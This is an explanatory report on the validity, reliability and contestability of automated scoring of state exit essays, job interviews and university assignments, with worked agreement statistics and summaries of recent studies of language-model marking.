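# Validity and appeal when AI scores exams, interviews and performance tasks

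## What do AI systems judge, and how do they produce a score?

Automated scoring uses software to score work that a person has produced, such as a school essay, a spoken answer in a language test or a recorded job interview. Testing specialists call such work a constructed response, because the candidate produces the answer instead of picking it from a list. A machine can match multiple-choice answers to a key, but trained people traditionally had to read or listen to each constructed response, which is slow and expensive. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that Texas hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023, after it redesigned its school tests to include many more written answers. With software scoring first, the state expected to need fewer than 2,000 in 2024.

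A score is an indirect measure of a construct, the ability or quality that a test's designers want to measure but nobody can observe directly. The construct might be writing skill for an essay test, or the capacity to do a certain job for an interview. *The black box of AI assessment* (Christodoulou and Wheadon, 2026) gives the example of a ten-word spelling test. Different markers would agree on every pupil's score, so the scoring has high reliability, which means that the score would stay much the same if someone repeated the scoring or the test. But the score would show little about how well the pupil writes. This is a problem of validity, which is how far evidence supports a particular interpretation and use of a score. Software can be extremely consistent, which makes it easy to mistake a reliable score for a valid one.

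### One essay, from the task to the diploma

In March 2026, New Jersey's eleventh-graders began taking a new high-school exit test, which the company Cambium Assessment runs for the state. According to the New Jersey Department of Education's *NJSLA-Adaptive and NJGPA-Adaptive Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, the writing part is a single essay written in one session. The essay gets two scores, one for composition and one for conventions such as grammar and spelling, each from a rubric (a written scoring guide).

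The design of a writing test can introduce errors that no scoring engine can correct, however accurate it is. The essays are first drafts, and the New Jersey Department of Education's *Writing Rubrics for the NJSLA-A and the NJGPA-A* warns against reading them as evidence about the full writing process in the state's standards. A student who drafts badly and revises well gets no credit for revising. One essay is also a small sample, and the same student might have done better with another topic.

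The engine learns from human scores. According to Government Technology's *New Jersey to Use AI to Score Standardized Writing Tests*, students wrote practice essays in October and November 2025, and human readers scored them to train the software. The engine therefore predicts the score a reader would give and doesn't measure writing skill directly. If the readers share a bias, such as rewarding length, the engine will reproduce it. The engine also has to be trained for particular tasks. Gibson (2024), in *NH is pausing its use of AI to grade standardized test essays*, reported that New Hampshire went back to human scoring in 2024, after at least five years of mostly automated scoring, because Cambium had not yet trained its engine on new essay prompts.

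Texas, another Cambium customer, gives some essays an automatic zero that no human checks, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*. These include blank pages, refusals such as "I don't know", essays of eight words or fewer, essays mostly in Spanish, and essays that copy about 80% of their text from the passage or the question. Of 357,552 third-grade essays, 9.6% (some 34,000) got a zero for being too short. Most of those zeros are probably right, but a badly chosen threshold would produce thousands of errors that no reader would see.

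For the remaining essays, the engine measures features of the text such as grammar, spelling, sentence variety, paragraphing and some that relate to meaning. Human readers score Texas essays in pairs, and the state reports the sum of their scores, so Cambium builds two statistical models, one to predict each reader's score. Each model gives a probability to every possible score, and the engine reports the most probable total. Suppose both models put 20% on a conventions score of 0, 50% on a 1 and 30% on a 2. Multiplying out the combinations makes 2 the most likely total, at 37%, closely followed by 3, at 30%, so the student gets a 2.

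The rounding method can change a student's mark. Dong, Darr and Lawes (2026), in *NZCER review of NZQA's internal Automated Text Scoring (ATS) Model Performance*, examined a New Zealand scoring engine that gives marks to two decimal places, whereas human markers give whole numbers. The programming languages Python and R round halves to the nearest even number by default, so 2.5 becomes 2 and 3.5 becomes 4. The reviewers rounded every half up instead, because the default might treat students unfairly.

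Human readers then rescore some essays. In Texas, another model estimates how likely the engine's score is to match a human's, and the least certain tenth go to human readers. Readers also score responses with unusual vocabulary or odd score patterns, and a random tenth as a check on the engine. They do not see the engine's score, and theirs replaces it. New Jersey officials describe a similar arrangement for "unusual" or "borderline" answers. These arrangements depend on how accurately certainty is estimated. Williamson (2026), in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for England's exam regulator Ofqual, cautions that the confidence values of current AI systems do not necessarily reflect their accuracy. If the engine scores an essay wrongly but with high confidence, a reader sees it only if it is flagged for another reason or selected at random.

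After a test is scored, the result is compared with a cut score, the score at which the decision changes. New Jersey combines essay and reading questions into one English score, and a student needs 450 to count as "Graduation Ready". Educators review the test questions and recommend a cut score using their judgement, under the supervision of measurement experts. The State Board of Education adopted the resulting cut score on August 5, 2026, months after the students had sat the test. The New Jersey Department of Education (2026) explained that the old cut score could not be used because the new test has a new scale. A two-point scoring error can fail a student who should have got 450, though it makes no difference to a student on 500.

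As a narrow safeguard, the state automatically has an additional human scorer rescore the essay if the student scored within two points of 450 and got the lowest possible score on both rubrics. A student with a 449 whose essay scored slightly above the minimum does not qualify. Failing the test does not by itself keep a student from getting a diploma, since students can retake it, use an approved substitute test or submit a portfolio of work. Scores also affect schools. When Texas corrected a batch of scores in an annual review, nine schools and five districts moved up in the state's A–F ratings, The Texas Tribune reported. The scoring engine had not graded any of those responses.

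The last stage is review at the candidate's request. Contestability means that a person can find out about a decision, challenge it with evidence and have it corrected. Automatic rescoring does not provide this, because the state chooses which essays to reread. In Texas, where schools can request rescoring, requests nearly tripled in 2026, according to San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026). Review matters more with software because a faulty engine can repeat one mistake across a whole state, while a tired reader affects only the essays they score. Government Technology reported that AI grading errors were blamed for 1,400 incorrect scores in Massachusetts in 2025.

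### Three kinds of scoring engine

The oldest kind is the feature-based engine, which combines measured features of a response with weights fitted to human scores. The American researcher Ellis Page introduced the first, Project Essay Grade, in 1966. As Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, recount, it used linear regression on surface features such as word count, sentence length and punctuation. The predicted score is a weighted sum:

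score = b₀ + b₁ × (number of words) + b₂ × (average sentence length) + b₃ × (punctuation count) + …

The weights b₀, b₁ and so on are the values that bring the predictions closest to the human scores in a training set. Good essays may tend to have more commas, so counting commas can help predict a score even though commas do not make an essay good. Later systems such as e-rater, from the testing organisation ETS, added many more measures of language. Their scores agreed well with those of human readers on the kinds of prompt used in training, but often agreed less well on other kinds.

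Williamson uses response length to illustrate a choice facing the designer of such an engine. Including length may bring the machine's scores closer to those of human readers, but it would make them a less pure measure of writing because length is not part of the construct.

Fine-tuned models don't use hand-picked features. The builder takes a language model, such as Google's BERT, that has already been trained on a huge body of text and trains it further on human-scored responses until its predictions match those scores. The model can use any pattern in the text that helps it predict the scores, without anyone having to name the pattern.

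To score with a prompted model, someone gives a general-purpose model such as GPT-4 the rubric and the response, perhaps with a few scored examples, and asks for a score. The model needs no training on local scores. This is attractive to exam boards in England, which rarely reuse or pre-test their questions and so have no scored answers to train an engine on before the exam. Researchers have taken up the method quickly. Li and colleagues found three 2023 studies of essay scoring by general-purpose language models, 31 from 2024 and 31 from the first eight months of 2025. But Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2024) point out in *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* that nothing explicitly connects a prompted model's scores to human ratings. Other engines are trained to match human ratings, whereas any agreement between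 a prompted model and human raters has to be demonstrated.

Williamson's paper compares the types of engine on several properties, which the table condenses.

| | Feature-based engine | Fine-tuned model | Prompted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can an expert fully explain how it reached the score? | Yes | No | No |
| Does the same response always get the same score? | Yes | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |
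| Does the engine's builder control the training data? | Yes, fully | Only the scored responses | No |
| Can it absorb bias from local human scoring? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can it absorb bias from other training text? | No | Yes | Yes |

The explanation row matters most to someone who wants to dispute a score. With a feature-based engine, an expert can list what lowered the score, such as short sentences, even if that is a disappointing answer to receive. For language models, some tools highlight the words that most influenced the result, but Williamson notes that their explanations can be misleading.

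Fine-tuned models score more consistently than prompted ones, whose output depends partly on temperature, a setting that controls how much the answers vary. Casabianca and colleagues therefore want anyone who scores with a prompted model to show that its scores are reproducible over time. They also note that the people using such a model often know little about its training data, because another company built it. This makes it hard to check in advance whether the data included much writing by people like the candidates.

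None of this settles which kind scores best. Williamson lists the reliability of the marks as an empirical question for every type of engine.

Most of the engines that score American state tests are not chatbots. New Jersey officials say that Cambium does not use generative AI, and Texas describes measuring features and fitting models, which sounds closest to a feature-based engine. In the Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests*, Andrew Ho, a Harvard professor who advises Texas on its tests, says people wrongly picture someone casually pasting students' answers into ChatGPT. But the Center for Assessment (2026), a nonprofit consulting firm, reports that large language models now supplement the traditional scoring systems, so the distinction is becoming less sharp.

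### Conducting, scoring, advising and deciding

"AI interview" can refer to software that conducts an interview or software that scores one. The first asks the questions and may choose follow-ups, while the second turns the answers into a number. Either can exist without the other. In an asynchronous video interview, the candidate records answers to preset questions with no interviewer present, and a recruiter may then watch every recording with no AI involved. A person can also hold the interview and have software score the transcript. The two kinds of software can introduce different errors. If the software conducting the interviews asks one applicant a harder follow-up than another, even a perfect scoring system would be comparing answers to different questions.

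It also matters how much weight the machine's score carries. In 2025, New Zealand used two engines for the same national writing test. A commercial engine gave live scores, with people also marking responses near the pass boundary, while the qualifications authority's own model only helped to check the quality of marking. In England, a machine may assist with marking but may not be the sole marker, and the awarding body City & Guilds tells assessors in *Using AI with confidence* that they remain fully accountable for their marks when they use AI tools.

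These arrangements have different weaknesses. If a person reviews every machine score, Williamson notes, the exam board saves no effort, and the reviewer may drift towards the machine's score. Having a human and the machine score separately, then investigating disagreements, avoids this influence but requires a full set of human marks. In hiring, a score meant as advice can easily become the decision. If a recruiter opens only the twenty top-ranked recordings out of two hundred, the software has rejected the other 180 applicants, even if the company calls it advisory.

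Williamson argues that the evidence for a scoring engine must be stronger when the stakes of the assessment are higher or the machine has more influence on the outcome. A wrong score on a practice essay does a student very little harm, and a teacher can correct it the next day. A wrong score on an exit exam or a job application does more harm and is harder to reverse. The same engine, with the same error rate, could be acceptable as a second check on human markers but unacceptable as the only marker.

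### How much of the scoring machines do

In New Jersey around 2016, one human and one machine scored each piece of writing, and a second human read it if the two scores differed widely, a former state assessment director told Government Technology. By 2025, the machine alone scored about 90% of essays. In its proposal for the 2026 test, Cambium assumed that 25% of responses would go to human readers, which would mean more human scoring than the year before, although news coverage presented the test as a turn to AI. The 25% figure is a planning assumption rather than a count of responses that humans scored.

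Texas reports that its spring 2024 reading and language arts tests produced 9,690,388 written responses, and that humans supplied the final score for 28.2% of them. The Texas Education Agency gives the state's minimum as 25%. In New Hampshire the human share was usually between 15% and 25%. Scott Marion of the Center for Assessment told Government Technology that he is comfortable with machines scoring about 80% of student writing, but that the systems still need human backup.

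Williamson describes automated essay scoring as well established in the GRE, an exam for graduate-school applicants, and in TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language. How widely AI scoring is used in job interviews is much harder to determine. Employers do not publish technical reports like those from state testing agencies, and adoption figures from companies that sell interview software are weak evidence of how many applicants a machine has scored.

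## What evidence would show that a machine's score is valid?

Companies and state agencies usually defend a scoring engine by citing how closely its scores match those of human readers. This evidence is useful, but it supports only some of the conclusions people draw from a score.

The psychologist Samuel Messick developed the view of validity that most testing specialists now accept. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), he argued that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score and the actions based on it, rather than to the test itself. An essay score might be good evidence that a student can organise a short argument but weak evidence that her school teaches writing well. So nobody can judge whether a scoring engine is valid without knowing which conclusion and which decision the score is for. Even then, the answer is rarely a plain yes or no. In *Validity of Test Interpretation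 and Use* (1990), Messick treated validity as a matter of degree, which new findings can raise or lower.

Messick described two threats to a score's validity. Construct underrepresentation means that the test leaves out an important part of what it is meant to measure, as a one-session essay leaves out revising. Construct-irrelevant variance means that scores depend on something the test isn't meant to measure. Difficult prose in a science test unfairly lowers poor readers' scores, and a musician who already knows the piece has an unfair advantage in a sight-reading exam. A scoring engine can have both faults, for instance if it ignores whether a student's claims are true and also rewards length.

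What counts as irrelevant depends on the construct. Messick pointed out that skill in communicating mathematical ideas might contaminate a test of mathematical knowledge, yet belong in a test of a broader "mathematical power". Likewise, the people who run a history exam have to decide whether it should measure spelling before anyone can say whether a scoring engine should count it.

Shepard (2016) defends treating a score's meaning and its use as a single question, because designers build a test for a particular purpose and the research has to show that it is adequate for that purpose. Some theorists would rather settle the meaning first and ask about the use separately. On Shepard's view, evidence that a scoring engine is adequate as a check on human readers does not show that it is adequate as the only reader.

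### One essay score as a chain of claims

The measurement theorist Michael Kane turned this view into a procedure. To build a validity argument, whoever wants to use a score writes down each claim that leads from the candidate's response to the decision, then checks the evidence for each one. The four steps in Kane's version are scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision. Suppose a student writes the New Jersey exit essay, the engine gives it a middling score, and her English total comes to 449, one point short of the standard.

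Scoring turns the essay into a number, which is claimed to reflect only the qualities in the rubric. The state needs evidence that the rubric describes good writing, that the readers who marked the training essays applied it properly, and that the engine matches careful readers by using features that are part of writing skill. The state can also test the engine by trying to trick it. *Where Assessment Validation and Responsible AI Meet* (Burstein and LaFlair, 2024) describes a 2002 study that invited people to trick ETS's e-rater engine into giving scores that were too high or too low. Long but repetitive essays distorted its scores.

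Generalisation is the step from a student's score on one essay to the average score they would get with other topics, on other days and from other markers. To test it, researchers have the same students write several essays, because rescoring a single essay tests the marker but doesn't show how much the score depends on the task. A feature-based engine can make this step look stronger than it is. It always gives the same essay the same score, but a student who knows a lot about one topic and little about the next may still get two very different scores.

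Extrapolation is the claim that test scores reflect how well students write outside the test, such as in a college paper or a report at work. Test data alone cannot support this claim. The state would have to compare scores with an independent measure, such as grades in courses with a lot of writing or a portfolio of revised work.

In the decision step, the state uses the score to decide who gets a diploma. It needs a reason for setting the cut score at 450, an estimate of how many students near that score wrongly pass or fail, and evidence about what happens to those who fail.

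Burstein and LaFlair, who work for Duolingo, which sells an online English test, stress that the steps build on one another. If the engine is biased against a group, or was trained on poor-quality scores, good evidence at later steps cannot repair the argument. The number of steps can vary. Carol Chapelle and colleagues used six for the TOEFL, adding claims that the test tasks resemble real language use, that the intended ability explains the scores, and that the scores are useful and benefit teaching.

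### Five sources of evidence

The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* are the main professional guidance on testing in the United States. The National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), the American Psychological Association (APA) and the American Educational Research Association (AERA) publish them jointly, according to NCME's *Testing Standards*. The 2014 edition lists five sources of validity evidence. The examples in the right-hand column apply these sources to a machine-scored essay.

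| Source of evidence | What an evaluator might examine |
|---|---|
| Test content | Whether the topics and the rubric cover the kinds of writing that the construct includes |
| Response processes | How students produced their essays, and which features the readers or the engine responded to |
| Internal structure | Whether the composition and conventions scores behave like two related skills or like one score reported twice |
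| Relations to other variables | Whether scores rise with other measures of writing, and less with measures of something else, such as typing speed |
| Consequences of testing | Whether the testing brings its promised benefits, and whether any harm comes from a flaw in the measurement |

The second row applies to markers as well as students. The Standards give the example of handwriting, which should not influence a reader who is judging an essay's content. The equivalent check on an engine is to find out which features most affect its scores.

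In discussing consequences, the Standards describe a school district that keeps children with low readiness scores out of kindergarten. The scores may correctly predict who would struggle there, but that does not show that staying out helps those children, who might gain more from kindergarten than from the alternative. In another example, a testing programme that moves to computer scoring to make grades more consistent loses the educational benefits of training teachers to grade more consistently.

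A programme needs evidence for every claim it makes, though it does not need all five kinds for every use. Strong evidence for one claim cannot make up for missing evidence on another. For example, Debelak and Ziegler (2026), in *Testing standards for AI-based scores in automated essay scoring*, evaluated a fine-tuned model's essay scores and found good internal consistency and some evidence of validity, but also signs that the scores were unfair across essay topics.

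No new edition has replaced the 2014 text. According to AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024), the three bodies appointed a committee in June 2024 to lead the revision. At a 2026 session for their members, AERA and NCME were still inviting comments on proposed changes, including some to the guidance on scoring.

### The usual thresholds for agreement

*A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (2012), by the ETS researchers Williamson, Xi and Breyer, contains the best-known rules for judging a scoring engine. Agreement with human scores is only one of the five areas it covers. The others are whether the engine suits the purpose of the test, whether its scores relate to independent measures, whether they generalize across tasks and test forms, and how they affect the whole population and its subgroups.

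For the agreement part, three numerical criteria have come into wide use, as Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, report:

- Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, should be at least 0.70 between engine and human.
- The engine's QWK with a human should be less than 0.10 below the QWK between two humans.
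- The standardised mean difference between engine and human scores should be less than 0.15.

If two readers agree at 0.82 and the engine agrees with them at 0.71, the engine meets the first criterion but fails the second. The third criterion detects an engine that scores too high or too low on average. If human scores have a standard deviation of one point, the engine's average must be within 0.15 points of theirs.

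The figure of 0.70 was chosen because its square, 0.49, means roughly that the engine accounts for half of the variation in scores and the rest is error. Requiring half is a convention, and meeting it doesn't show that the errors are small enough for a graduation decision. Williamson and colleagues also wrote their guidelines for engines that complement human scoring in high-stakes tests, so an engine that scores most essays alone arguably needs to meet a higher standard. Live programmes use these measures; the Texas Education Agency, for example, evaluates its engine by exact agreement, QWK and the standardised mean difference.

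QWK compares an engine's disagreements with those that chance would produce:

QWK = 1 − [ Σ (i − j)² × Oᵢⱼ ] / [ Σ (i − j)² × Eᵢⱼ ]

Here i is the human score and j is the engine's score. Oᵢⱼ is the number of essays that got that pair of scores. Eᵢⱼ is the number expected to get it if the engine assigned the same mix of scores at random. Because of the squaring, a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

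Suppose humans and an engine both score 100 essays from 0 to 2:

| | Engine: 0 | Engine: 1 | Engine: 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human: 0 | 8 | 12 | 0 | 20 |
| Human: 1 | 4 | 52 | 4 | 60 |
| Human: 2 | 0 | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 12 | 76 | 12 | 100 |

The engine's score differs from the human score on 32 essays, always by one point, so the top sum is 32. The bottom sum uses the counts expected by chance. For example, humans gave a 0 to 20 of the 100 essays and the engine gave a 1 to 76, so chance would put 20 × 76 / 100 = 15.2 essays in the cell for a human 0 and an engine 1. The four cells with a one-point gap add up to 44.8 essays. The two cells with a two-point gap hold 4.8 essays, each counted four times, which adds 19.2. The total is 64, and QWK is 1 − 32/64 = 0.50.

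This engine marked up 12 of the 20 weakest essays and marked down 12 of the 20 best. A seller could still truthfully say that it agrees exactly with humans on 68% of essays, agrees within one point on 100%, and gives the same average score. A program that ignores the essay and always answers 1 gets 60% exact agreement, 100% agreement within one point, and the same average. Its QWK is 0, because its 40 disagreements are exactly what would be expected by chance.

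On a scale from 0 to 2, a machine's score is within one point of the human score unless one is 0 and the other is 2, so a machine that gives every response a 1 always meets this standard. Agreement within one point means more on a longer scale, but readers still need to know how widely the human scores varied and how well a constant guess would have done.

### Why matching human readers is not enough

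Low agreement between a scoring engine and a human reader can reflect poor human marking. Measurement specialists define a response's true score as the average it would get from an unlimited number of readers, and any one reader's score will be somewhat above or below it. Even an engine that always gave the true score would therefore disagree with individual readers. If two readers' scores correlate at 0.50, that engine's scores would correlate with either reader's at only about 0.71, the square root of 0.50.

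Casabianca and colleagues explore a statistic that allows for this, the proportional reduction in mean-squared error (PRMSE):

PRMSE = 1 − (average squared gap between engine score and true score) / (variance of the true scores)

A value of 1 means that the engine predicts the true score perfectly, and 0 means that it does no better than giving everyone the average score. Nobody can observe a true score, but if two people have scored the same responses, analysts can estimate how noisy human scoring is and subtract that noise from the engine's apparent error. The method's main drawback is that it requires double scoring. As of 2023, there was also no accepted threshold for the value.

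PRMSE can also conflict with the older statistics. The ETS team found one test item with a QWK of 0.86 and almost no difference in means, which would normally count as a pass, but a PRMSE of only 0.25. These figures are hard to reconcile because an engine that agrees so well with individual readers should normally track their average at least as well. The conflict may have more to do with the sample of double-scored responses than with the engine.

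An engine can also match human scores for the wrong reasons. Burstein and LaFlair describe how Ellis Page's original system relied on the fourth root of an essay's word count, which rises more slowly as essays get longer. Going from 100 to 200 words adds 0.60, while going from 500 to 600 adds 0.22. This measure can predict human scores because, among students who are trying to write well, the better writers often write more. Once students learn that longer essays score higher, weak writers can pad their essays, and length stops being a reliable sign of good writing. The agreement figures from the original study would stay the same, even though the scores would have become a much worse measure of writing ability.

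Average agreement can also hide errors at the cut score. Suppose that humans score 100 essays from 0 to 4, with 20 essays at each score, and that 2 is a pass. The engine matches the human scores except that it gives half of the 1s a 2 and half of the 2s a 1. QWK is 0.95, every engine score is within one point of the human score, and the averages are identical. But 20 of the 100 students get the wrong result, and for the 40 students whom the humans scored 1 or 2, the engine is no better than a coin toss. Anyone who uses scores to pass or fail people should therefore report how often the engine changes the decision as well as the score.

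### When an engine may be better than one human marker

Noise in human scores is also the best argument for machine scoring. If the goal is to estimate the true score, a consistent engine can do better than a single reader. Casabianca and colleagues give an example from an English test for schoolchildren, in which students described a picture for a score of 0, 1 or 2. Two human readers' scores correlated at 0.823, which implies a correlation with the true score of about 0.91 for one reader and about 0.95 for the average of two. The engine's estimated correlation with the true score was 0.993, so replacing a single reader with the engine would probably make scores on that item more accurate.

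Human scoring is also hard to run well at scale. In a paper comparing human and machine scoring, ETS notes that a testing organisation has to recruit, train, certify and monitor its readers, and retrain some of them. More than 655,000 people took the GRE in 2012 and each wrote two essays, so there were over 1.3 million essays to score.

The picture item is a favourable case, though, because the researchers chose it for the engine's very good performance, and the task was short with only three possible scores. More importantly, the true score in this calculation is the average opinion of human readers, so an engine can track it almost perfectly and still share any bias the readers have in common. The argument is strongest where people broadly agree on what a good answer is and differ mainly through carelessness or fatigue, and weaker where the experts themselves may be rewarding the wrong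 thing.

### Extra evidence for generative models

In their paper on generative AI, Casabianca and colleagues start from the evidence that testing programmes already collect for human readers and older scoring engines. For generative models, they add other kinds of evidence, including evidence that a prompted model agrees with human readers and that its scores are repeatable. They illustrate these additions with data from three standardised tests.

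Repeatability is easier to show than validity, and it can make scores seem more valid than they are. Zhao and Li (2026), in *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring*, had three language models score 996 short science answers three times each. Averaged over the three runs, the scores were extremely reliable, at 0.977 to 0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But they agreed only moderately with the dataset's official right-or-wrong labels, with chance-corrected kappas between 0.49 and 0.59. DeepSeek was the most repeatable model, but GPT was best at separating right answers from wrong ones.

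The models also differed in severity. With the same pass mark of 3 out of 4, GPT accepted 69% of the answers that were officially correct, and Qianwen accepted 50%. A programme that switched models and kept its old cut score could fail many more people without anyone deciding to raise the standard. It would need to recheck the cut score after every change of model.

### How employers validate a hiring test

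Hiring specialists traditionally use three strategies, whose names come from the separate types of validity that Messick wanted to unify.

Content validation tries to show that a test samples the work done in the job. Analysts list the job's tasks, experts rate how important and frequent each one is, and the employer builds a test from the highest-rated ones, such as a debugging exercise for a programmer. With an AI-scored interview, this evidence has to cover the scoring as well as the questions. Questions about handling angry customers may be relevant to the job, but the scores will be a poor measure of that skill if the engine gives high scores mostly for fluent speech.

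In construct validation, the employer has to show that the score measures a trait, such as conscientiousness, and that the trait matters for the job. To show that the score measures the trait, the employer compares it with other measures of the same trait and with measures of different traits.

Criterion validation tests whether scores predict an outcome that matters, usually job performance. In a predictive study, the employer scores applicants, hires some of them and compares their scores with their later performance. In a concurrent study, the employer tests current employees and compares their scores with their current performance. A concurrent study is quicker, but current employees have already been selected once and may not try as hard as applicants.

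Criterion validation is difficult to do well, though it seems the most direct test. An employer can observe the job performance only of people it hired. If it hired those with high scores, the study covers a narrow range of scores, and this range restriction lowers the correlation between scores and performance. Suppose scores correlate with true performance at 0.40 among all applicants, and the employer hires the top-scoring 20%. Under the usual statistical assumptions, the correlation among those hired is about 0.20.

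The measure of performance is often poor too. Many employers rely on supervisors' ratings, and supervisors disagree. If two supervisors' ratings of the same employees correlate at 0.50, the observed correlation falls again, from 0.20 to about 0.14. With 100 employees in the study, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.06 to 0.33, so researchers would struggle to distinguish a useful test from a useless one.

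Statisticians can correct for both problems, but the corrections depend on assumptions about the missing applicants and the quality of the ratings. The Standards therefore call for reporting both the adjusted and unadjusted figures. Employers can also borrow evidence from a meta-analysis, which pools many earlier studies, if the tests and jobs in those studies are similar enough to their own, but a new interview engine may have few comparable studies. When small samples, bad criteria or narrow score ranges rule out a criterion study, Messick would put more weight on evidence that the test measures its construct and that the construct matters for the job.

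Statistical corrections can't help if the ratings favour the wrong people. Supervisors who are impressed by confident talkers will rate them highly, so an engine that scores confident talk highly will appear to predict good performance even if those employees do no better work. To check whether they do, the employer needs a measure of performance that doesn't depend on the same impression, such as error rates or completed repairs.

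## How closely do machine marks of essays match expert marks?

Published results range from agreement no better than chance to almost perfect agreement. Li and colleagues collected 65 studies, dated between January 2022 and August 2025, in which general-purpose language models scored essays that people had also scored. They recorded a quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, for 38 of the studies. The values ranged from 0.00 to 0.97, and many were below the usual minimum of 0.70.

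The researchers gave no overall average because the studies were too hard to compare. Some reported only their best result, while others reported a range. For another 22 studies, the researchers could record only a correlation, which can be high even when a machine marks every essay ten points too low.

The spread likely has several causes. The writers ranged from primary-school pupils to adults, and the essays were in seven languages. Models and prompts differed, and careless human marking can lower agreement as much as a poor model can. In one study, QWK ranged from 0.03 to 0.59 depending on the model, the prompting method and the set of essays. Agreement tended to be higher with newer models, with detailed rubrics and example essays, and on well-known public essay collections. But few researchers had varied these factors systematically, so nobody could say which mattered. Most of the studies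 used GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, which are now several generations old, and only seven studies clearly tested essays meant to show subject knowledge.

### The same models at three universities

In a more controlled test, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (*Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, 2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology assignments out of 100 in March 2026. Staff at Cambridge, Nottingham and Manchester Metropolitan universities had already marked the assignments for students' degrees. The researchers gave the models no marked examples, because university staff who experiment with AI marking mostly just prompt a general-purpose model.

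The researchers wrote 27 prompts by varying three features. Each prompt included no marking criteria, a summary of them or the full rubric. It left out the usual distribution of marks, included it, or included it with a warning against bunching marks in the middle. It also had the model give a mark directly, criterion by criterion, or after choosing a degree class. The researchers tried every prompt on a fifth of the assignments, kept the most accurate one for each model, and tested it on the other 608. The table gives the resulting QWK.

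| | Cambridge | Nottingham | Manchester Met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.493 | 0.409 | 0.334 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.484 | 0.378 | 0.318 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.609 | 0.345 | 0.282 |
| Best way of averaging the three | 0.616 | 0.420 | 0.345 |

GPT-5.4 was the best single model at Cambridge and the worst at the other two universities. Depending on the model and the university, between 35% and 63% of assignments received the same degree class from the model as from the human marker. The University of Cambridge's *AI in university assessment*, a report on the same project, judged this level of agreement too low for confident deployment.

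Better prompts did not solve the problem. The full rubric helped none of the models and increased Gemini's average error by 1.3 marks, which goes against the tendency in Li and colleagues' synthesis. Supplying the usual distribution of marks reduced the average error for Claude and Gemini by about half a mark, but the warning against bunching helped no model. Each model had a different best prompt. A prompt's results at one university were also a poor guide to its results at another, though the samples for that comparison were small.

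Manchester Met had more very high and very low marks than Cambridge, but this explains only about an eighth of the difference in average error. The difference arose mostly because the models were less accurate at Manchester Met on work of the same class. The study cannot show whether the assignments, the students' writing or the human marking was responsible. It covers only psychology, so the figures for history or engineering could be quite different. Still, if results don't carry over between three psychology departments in one country, a successful trial elsewhere is weak evidence that a university can trust the same model.

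### How well do experts agree with one another?

Expert marking is less consistent than many students probably assume. Corsi and colleagues cite a 1997 study of a British psychology degree, in which correlations between two markers' scores for the same work ranged from 0.47 to 0.93 on compulsory units and were lower on optional ones. A 1990 study of university exam answers found correlations of 0.47 to 0.72. In Estonia's 2024 school-leaving exam, two markers disagreed so widely on 8.5% of 7,672 essays that a third marker had to read them, according to *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues, 2026). Of the 96 students who appealed that year, 60% got a higher score, although students who appeal are not a random sample.

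These figures are correlations, so they can be fairly compared with the models' correlations but not with their QWK. The best single model's marks had a rank correlation with the human marks of 0.67 at Cambridge, 0.46 at Nottingham and 0.43 at Manchester Met. The Cambridge figure is well within the human range, and the other two are just below it.

That range, however, is too wide to show how close the best model came to the highest correlation possible. Noise in a single marker's scores limits how well even a perfect machine could match them, and the ceiling is the square root of the correlation between two markers. If two Cambridge markers would have correlated at 0.47, the ceiling is 0.69 and the best model almost reached it, but if they would have correlated at 0.93, the ceiling is 0.96 and the model fell far short. Nobody can work out which case applies, because each assignment in the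 study had only one final mark, which staff had moderated.

A better study design has several people mark the same work and treats the machine as one more marker. Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*, did this with 631 German responses from economics and medical education, each rated by two to five people. They replaced one human rater with a language model and checked whether agreement in the group fell. With the best-performing combination of model and prompt, agreement held steady or improved on 91 of 103 scoring criteria. This is encouraging for prompted models, especially as all 15 were open-weight, so a university can run them on its own computers. But the team tried 523 prompt configurations, and the best performer among so many will usually do somewhat worse on new responses.

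### Why machine marks bunch in the middle

All three models in the psychology study compressed the mark scale. On average, they marked work almost 12 marks too high if humans had given it less than 50, and almost 12 too low if humans had given it a first (70 or above). For work that humans had marked in the low 60s, the average error was under 4 marks. When the human marks for two assignments were 10 apart, the models' marks were only 2.5 to 3 apart. Marking like this looks accurate on average but is least accurate for students who might fail or get a first.

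Even a perfect machine's marks would be somewhat compressed compared with human marks. An assignment with a very high mark was probably marked a little generously, so its true score is likely to be closer to the average. If two markers correlate at 0.47, a 10-mark gap between assignments' human marks corresponds to a gap of about 4.7 in their true scores. The models' gap was smaller still, so noisy human marking can explain only part of the compression.

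Averaging the three models didn't remove the compression, because they made the same mistakes. Second marking works when two people's errors are partly independent and cancel out. For *n* markers with equally large errors that correlate at *r*, the typical error of their average is:

error of the average = error of one marker × √[(1 + (n − 1) × r) / n]

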